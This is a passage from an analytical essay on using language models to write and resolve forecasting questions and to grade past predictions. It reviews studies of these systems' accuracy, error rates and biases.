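1. It starts from 2,500 short texts, which were 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of company revenue forecasts.
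2. For each text, an AI agent with web access proposes up to seven draft questions whose general meaning is clear but whose wording is still loose. This produced 14,073 drafts.
3. A second agent refines each draft by adding definitions, dates, a source and background.
4. Further agents check each refined question. They rate its quality and its clarity from "bad" to "great", and estimate whether an AI agent will be able to resolve it. Only questions with "great" on both scales and "very certainly yes" on the last check stay in the set. The system then removes duplicates.
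5. After the deadline, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up the answer. If they disagree, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 breaks the tie.

The checks and the removal of duplicates cut the 14,073 refined questions to 1,499, about 11% of them. The largest topic was regulatory and policy actions, with 337 questions (22.5%), such as whether a British sentencing bill would receive royal assent by the end of 2025. All the questions were about the last eleven weeks of 2025.

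An expert forecaster then resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each even with AI assistance. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 325 hours. Three of the 100 had to be annulled, and Bosse and colleagues estimate from this an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The system had resolved four of the 100 wrongly, which gives an estimated error rate of about 5%. It resolved one question as yes that should have been no, one as no that should have been yes, and two that it should have annulled.

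These rates are good for a system that works without human help, but the samples are small. The 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate could be as high as Metaculus's. The system is also bad at detecting failed questions. It annulled only 5 of the 1,499 questions, whereas a 4% rate implies about 60. Without Claude it would have annulled none, because Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the rules allowed the source.

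Outside forecasters also rated a sample of 149 questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* reports 122 accepted questions (75.2%), 25 that could be resolved but were uninteresting, and 12 that were flawed. These figures contain a mistake, because the three counts add up to 159 and 122 is 81.9% of 149. The first count is probably a typing error for 112, which would make both the total and the percentage correct.

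The system wrote new questions about the next few months and kept the ones that looked easy to resolve, so its low annulment rate doesn't show that language models can turn any prediction about AI governance into a good question. A forecast that the EU AI Act would be "softer than anticipated" would probably have failed the clarity check, and so would much of what people have written about how governments will respond to AI. Many Metaculus questions also stay open for years, which leaves more time for an agency to stop publishing a figure or for something to happen that the rules don't cover. Even in eleven weeks, a US government shutdown cut off the data for one of the 100 checked questions.

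A scorer who applied the same instructions to an old claim could also end up scoring a different one. The instructions require the refining agent to put the quality of the question above faithfulness to the draft, and to change numerical thresholds to make the outcome as uncertain as possible. This is sensible for testing forecasters, but if a writer predicted that governments would spend $10 billion on AI safety and the agent changed this to $2 billion, the answer would be of little use in judging her prediction. For scoring, the agent should have to keep the original threshold even if the resulting question is trivial.

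Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would carry out the plan within three months almost always resolved no. A set full of such questions would make it easy for pessimists to score well. The system also had trouble proving that something obscure had not happened. For example, Gemini wrongly resolved a question about additions to a US sanctions list because it took a lack of search results to mean that nothing had been added. Questions about fines or staffing at an AI regulator could be resolved wrongly for the same reason.

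Even a few wrong resolutions can distort a comparison between good forecasters. Suppose one forecaster assigns a probability of 98% to every event on a long list, another assigns 90%, and all the events happen. Their Brier scores should be 0.0004 and 0.01. If the system records 2% of the events as not having happened, the scores become 0.0196 and 0.026, and the gap between them shrinks by a third.

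### How accurately models resolve questions

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) found lower accuracy on questions that nobody had selected for being easy to resolve. Kota gave three models the same search results and tested them on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. The best model was right 82.4% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 59% of the time. Letting the models vote, with more weight for confident answers, raised accuracy to 83.4%, or about 12 more correct answers.

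Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. By the formula for effective sample size, three models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, which Kota attributes to models switching from correct answers to wrong ones that other models had argued for confidently. A scorer who uses several models should therefore keep their answers separate, as Lehner and colleagues did with human outcome raters.

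Disagreement between the models was still useful as a warning. When all three agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. The voting result implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest, so Kota proposes sending those to people. The models were right on over 92% of questions about sports and finance but under 67% of questions about companies. Newer systems outperform all three models, so these percentages probably understate what is possible now. The correlated errors may persist in newer models, which also learn from similar data and search the same web.

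Disputed questions are closer to the hard cases in AI governance. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket questions and compared their answers with the final rulings by holders of the UMA token. The best model agreed with 89.6% of the rulings and the worst with 71.4%. But a model can agree with a ruling that is wrong. For example, a model that answered in March 2025 that Ukraine had agreed to the minerals deal would have matched the official result, which Polymarket itself considered contrary to its rules.

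Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict from the rules alone which questions people would dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time on a set where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from confusing events rather than unclear wording. That may be partly right, but the models may also be bad at spotting unclear wording. One dispute they describe was about whether Ukraine's president had worn a "suit", and defining the word would have prevented most of it. If models can't recognise such words in advance, FutureSearch's clarity check may also miss some.

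### Having models grade old predictions

To grade old predictions, a model must find them in a text, judge what each one meant, and look up what happened. Comparing a model's scores for Isaac Asimov's predictions with Arb Research's probably makes the model look better than it is, because Spicer adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. He expected about 90% agreement if he gave the model more examples, but this would show only that it could imitate Arb, whose scores were also judgements. A fair test would settle the instructions using one article and then measure agreement on others.

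He was also unsure whether the method would work on texts with implicit predictions. Asimov's newspaper article made fairly explicit claims about technology, but writers on AI governance often imply a prediction while arguing for something else, for example by saying that a voluntary code is pointless because companies will ignore it. One model may extract such a statement as a forecast while another classifies it as an argument.

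In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) tried grading on a much larger scale. He had GPT-5.1 read 930 discussions from December 2015 on Hacker News, a technology forum, and grade the commenters on how well their comments had held up. The job took about an hour and cost $58, or about six cents a discussion.

The low price makes it possible to grade everything a group of people wrote instead of only their most famous predictions, which removes one source of cherry-picking. But the grades are not yet good evidence of who forecast well. The instructions asked for letter grades but did not define them or give resolution criteria. The model received each comment together with the outcome, so hindsight could lead it to grade a vague remark as a correct prediction. Karpathy was impressed by the analyses but reports no comparison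 with human graders.

A scorer could avoid some of this by dividing the work between several models, as Lehner and colleagues divided it between people. Ideally, a model trained before the events would estimate how confident each prediction sounded, since it can't be influenced by outcomes it has never read about. The same model could draft the resolution criteria. Human readers lack this advantage because they can't forget what happened, but older models are worse than newer ones at following detailed instructions.

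People would still need to check a random sample of the verdicts, and they should look at both how many are wrong and which group the errors favor. For example, a model might judge 50 predictions by optimists and 50 by pessimists and get five verdicts wrong. If the errors count against both groups about equally, the comparison between them will hardly change, but if all five count against the pessimists, the pessimists' success rate will be 10 percentage points too low.
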